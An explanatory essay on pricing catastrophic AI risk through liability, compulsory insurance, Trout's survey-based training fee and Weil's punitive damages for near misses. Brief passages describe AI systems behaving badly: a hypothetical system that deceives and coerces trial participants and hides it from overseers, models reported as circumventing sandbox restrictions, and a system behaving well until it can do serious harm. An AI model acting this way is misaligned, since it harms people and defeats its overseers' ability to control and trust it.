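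A larger retention doesn't require anyone to know the odds. Suppose the developer at fault owed the first $10 billion of the industry's layer alone and the five developers shared the other $10 billion. The developer at fault would pay $12 billion, and the test would save it $12 million a year, slightly more than the test costs. Victims and taxpayers would be no worse off than under the equal split. Each developer would have to prove in advance that it could pay, as reactor owners do every year.

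Safety conditions could achieve more than a premium or a retention, because the government could require safety tests directly. Enforcing the conditions would require an agency with the staff to judge whether a developer had met them and the power to act if it had not.

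## AI harms larger than any payer

Under the layered schemes, such as the one Trout and colleagues propose, the government pays whatever insurers and developers cannot. That could work for a loss of $100 billion, but some AI researchers fear harms that no government could pay for, up to human extinction. Lawsuits and insurance would do little to deter a developer from risking such harms. Trout and the law professor Gabriel Weil have each proposed a way to make developers pay for that risk before such a harm occurs.

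### Three kinds of extreme loss

American regulators value a life at about $10 million when they weigh the costs and benefits of a rule. The table uses that figure and the same $20 billion of developer assets as the earlier examples.

| Kind of loss | Example | Harm | Last payer | Share the developer could pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too large for insurers | A defect in a widely used model | $100 billion | A government | 20% |
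| Too large for any state | An engineered pandemic that kills 10 million people | $100 trillion | Nobody, for most of it | 0.02% |
| No one left to compensate | Human extinction | $80,000 trillion | Nobody | 0.000025% |

In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), Weil says that insurance policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, enough to compensate for about 1,000 deaths. A government can pay much more because it can borrow. Congress approved roughly $5 trillion of relief during the COVID-19 pandemic, but investors lent the money because they expected the economy to recover. If a disaster wrecked the tax system or the bond market, a government might be unable to cover even a much smaller loss. Weil also says that some disasters could leave the courts unable to function, so victims couldn't collect even from a developer that still had money.

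Ulrich Beck treated a lack of insurance as a warning sign of dangers too large for any payer to cover, though insurers also turn down much smaller risks.

### How the incentive disappears

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), a law review article, describes a developer with $5 billion of assets whose model might cause $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose among three safety programmes. The table shows the total cost of each if the developer were liable whether or not it was careful.

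| Safety programme | Price | Chance of disaster | Price plus the developer's expected liability | Price plus everyone's expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The developer picks the basic programme, although the comprehensive one is best for everyone else. Ramakrishnan prefers a negligence rule, under which a careful developer owes nothing, and argues that it would encourage both of the better programmes. On his figures, it would encourage only the advanced one. If a court excused developers with the advanced programme, that programme would cost the developer $50 million in total, less than the basic one. If the court excused only those with the comprehensive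 programme, the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid an expected $50 million in liability, so it would stay with the basic one.

Compulsory insurance extends the incentive to take care up to the policy limit. An insurer with a $10 billion limit would charge the same premium for a disaster costing $100 billion as for an equally likely one costing $100 trillion. A government that expects to pay for losses above the limit has a budgetary reason to charge for that risk, but Trout points out that this reason doesn't hold for existential risks, because governments could not pay for those either.

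Competing insurers would charge almost nothing for cover against human extinction, because no one would survive to make a claim. A law requiring such cover would therefore not make anyone more careful.

Developers would still risk their own survival, but Weil argues that this restrains them far too little. He imagines a company with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and a 50% chance of making $100 billion. The expected profit is $50 billion. If the company is worth $1 trillion, the expected loss to its shareholders is $1 million. The expected loss of life is $80 billion, counting the eight billion people alive now and valuing each life at $10 million.

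A developer that has already caused a ruinous harm may become more reckless. Ramakrishnan notes that years can pass before a court orders payment, and that in the meantime the company might "gamble for resurrection" by rushing out a risky product that could earn enough to save it. Since the company will probably go bankrupt anyway, it would have little more to lose from another disaster.

### Trout's fee and the Bayesian Truth Serum

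Under Trout's government indemnity, the fee for each training run would reflect the chance and size of the disasters the model might cause. An agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and a yearly survey of experts would supply the probabilities. Developers would have to take part in the latest survey before they could train a new frontier model. Trout also describes the scheme as a Pigouvian tax, meaning a tax equal to the harm an activity imposes on others. This description fits the largest losses better than "insurance" because the fee matters for those losses and the promise to pay doesn't.

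An ordinary survey gives experts no reason to think hard or answer honestly, and nobody can check their answers against disasters that have never happened. The Bayesian Truth Serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec published in 2004, pays experts according to one another's answers instead. Each expert gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give it. An answer then earns

score = ln(share who gave the answer / average predicted share),

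where the average is a geometric mean. A further payment rewards accurate predictions. Answers that turn out more common than people predicted therefore earn money, and answers that turn out less common lose it.

Suppose the question is whether a planned model has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a certain disaster. Every expert knows that either 40% or 10% of the field privately thinks so, and considers the two equally likely. An expert who thinks the answer is yes will treat that opinion as a clue about everyone else's. For that expert, the chance that 40% agree rises from 50% to 80%, and the predicted share of yes answers is 34%. An expert who thinks the answer is no predicts 22%. If everyone answers honestly, the scores are:

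| Share who think yes | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | +0.42 | −0.20 |
| 10% | −0.83 | +0.16 |

At $10,000 a point, an expert who thinks the answer is yes can expect to gain about $1,700 by saying yes and lose about $1,200 by saying no. An expert who thinks the answer is no can expect to gain about $180 by saying no and lose about $3,300 by saying yes. Honesty is the more profitable choice only for an expert who expects most of the others to be honest too.

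A few thousand dollars won't persuade a developer to give answers that raise its own fee by hundreds of millions. Trout suggests either much larger payments or ignoring a developer's answers when the agency sets that developer's fee. The second option would give each developer a reason to exaggerate, because high estimates would raise its rivals' fees. Trout therefore wants most of the experts to have no stake in the result. He would also fine collusion heavily, reward whistleblowers and bar participants from polling other experts just before the survey.

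Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research, using a matching formula called quadratic financing. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its private contributions. If five developers give $1 million each, the project gets $25 million, of which the government pays $20 million. If a single developer gives $5 million, the government adds nothing. The formula favours research that several companies want but none would fund alone.

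### Weil's damages for near misses

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that might have become uninsurable catastrophes. Courts can't collect damages for the catastrophe itself, but they can after a smaller accident. The punitive damages would be added to compensation for the plaintiff's harm, to reflect the catastrophe the developer had risked.

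His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. When it struggles to recruit people honestly, it deceives and coerces them and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury decides that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, so the expected harm was $2 billion. Each plaintiff receives $100,000 in compensation and $20 million in punitive damages.

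Weil gives the general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

S is one plaintiff's punitive damages, and N is the expected harm that no court could make the developer pay for. CP is the plaintiff's compensation, and CT is the total harm that courts could compensate. EP measures how much precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also have reduced the catastrophic risk, and EA is the average of EP over all such injuries. In the clinical trial, CP/CT is 1/100, and EP/EA is 1 because the example treats every injury alike. If preventing one participant's injury would have reduced the catastrophic risk only half as much as average, that participant would receive $10 million in punitive damages.

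American law would have to change first. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness and seldom allow a high multiple of the compensation. In this case the multiple would be 200. Courts have not adopted a related proposal that Shavell and the economist Mitchell Polinsky made decades ago, that punitive damages should make up for the cases in which an injurer escapes liability. Weil, who told AXRP that he doesn't expect courts to make the change themselves, thinks legislation is more likely.

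### Can anyone estimate the probability?

Both proposals multiply a tiny probability by an enormous harm, so a small error in the probability can change the result completely.

| Chance per training run | Fee for a $10 trillion disaster | Fee for extinction, at $80,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $80 trillion |
| 1 in 1 million | $10 million | $80 billion |
| 1 in 1 billion | $10,000 | $80 million |

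A fee based on a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would be $80 billion, enough to stop any training run, whereas a one-in-a-billion chance would mean a fee of $80 million, which a large developer could treat as an ordinary expense. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish between those two probabilities. The Bayesian Truth Serum encourages experts to report what they believe, but it can't make their beliefs accurate. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

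How the agency combines the experts' estimates matters almost as much. If 90 experts put the chance of the $10 trillion disaster at 1 in 1 million and 10 put it at 1 in 1,000, the fee is $10 million using the median estimate and about $1 billion using the average.

Weil replies that any policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury will at least know how the system failed. That is an advantage over a survey, but the jury has to judge what a reasonable developer would have believed when deploying the system, and people who have just heard about an accident may find it hard to set that knowledge aside. Trout expects juries' estimates to vary widely, and thinks developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research.

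### Do near misses resemble the worst case?

Some near misses seem likely. Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted by Bloomberg Law, says models have been observed "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions". The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 caused damage limited enough for a court to award compensation.

However, a system capable of causing a catastrophe might behave well until it could do serious harm, with no small accident first. Weil concedes that his scheme works badly if developers expect few warnings. In a comment under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also accepts that companies might learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. He guards against this with the term EP/EA, which lowers the damages for accidents whose prevention would do little to reduce the risk of catastrophe. But somebody would have to estimate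 that term using evidence from the accidents themselves.

The size of the award also depends on how likely a near miss was. If the clinical trial had a 10% chance of harming anyone before a catastrophe, a developer facing a $2 billion award would expect to pay only $200 million for a $2 billion risk. The court would have to award $20 billion to restore the full incentive. Weil's formula gives that result if CT is the harm the developer should have expected, which is $1 million here. But he also suggests that juries could use the harm the system actually did, which would leave the award at $2 billion.

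### Developers that cannot pay

A $20 billion award would take everything the developer in the earlier examples owned. If the chance of a near miss were 1%, the award would have to be $200 billion, and the developer would be judgment-proof again. A start-up with $100 million couldn't pay even the $2 billion award. Trout's fee avoids this problem because it is due before the training run, so a developer that can't pay can't train the model.

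Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance, with higher limits for more dangerous models. Insurers would then have to pay punitive damages, but several states, including New York and California, don't let them. Legislators would also need to change those rules.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes another remedy, in which rival developers would jointly pay whatever the responsible company couldn't. Each would contribute according to its risk, which regulators could estimate from its computing power and AI revenue, much as the American deposit insurer charges riskier banks more. This would give developers a reason to watch one another. But five developers with $20 billion each could pay only $100 billion together, or 0.1% of a $100 trillion loss.

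### Prices, licences and bans

A fee lets any developer that can afford it go ahead, and no payment can compensate the dead. Some people would therefore rather ban the most dangerous systems, license them or limit how fast companies develop them. Ramakrishnan favours regulation before deployment. He argues that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from studying their own models, because a record of known dangers helps plaintiffs. He suggests that legislators could also make directors personally liable for a catastrophe if their company had not hired independent investigators, which would put the directors' own money at risk even after the company had lost all its assets.

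Weil doubts that regulators can write good rules, since nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems safe. He writes that the only rule that would ensure safety is a worldwide ban on models above some level of capability, which he thinks would be extremely hard to enforce. The threshold would also be hard to set because, as Lawfare points out, a rule that covers only models above a fixed size may miss smaller ones that become just as dangerous.

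His insurance requirement is itself close to a licensing system. A regulator would decide the worst harm a model could do, and the developer could deploy it only after finding an insurer for that amount. No such insurer exists for a loss of $100 trillion, so the requirement would amount to a ban. If the regulator lowered the required amount to what insurers offer, developers could comply, but the insurance would no longer reflect most of the danger.

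The best argument for pricing is that a regulator needs much the same estimates to decide whether to issue a licence. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion of benefits and its only danger is extinction, valued at $80,000 trillion. The expected harm exceeds the benefits if the chance of extinction is above about 1 in 1.6 million. Setting a fee requires an estimate of the probability itself, but a licensing decision requires only knowing whether it exceeds that threshold. Experts whose estimates ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 could not agree on a fee, but they would all refuse the licence. Trout's survey could therefore be useful to a licensing agency even if the government never charged a fee. Trout doesn't present insurance as a full substitute for regulation, and expects the risk estimates it produces to make regulation easier.

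If the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, the agency has to decide which mistake would be worse. Refusing a safe model would forfeit $50 billion of benefits, perhaps only for a time, while approving a fatal one could not be undone. That is a strong reason for caution when experts can identify a specific way a model might cause extinction, but a much weaker one when the estimate is a guess of one in a million, because a similar guess could justify banning almost any new technology.
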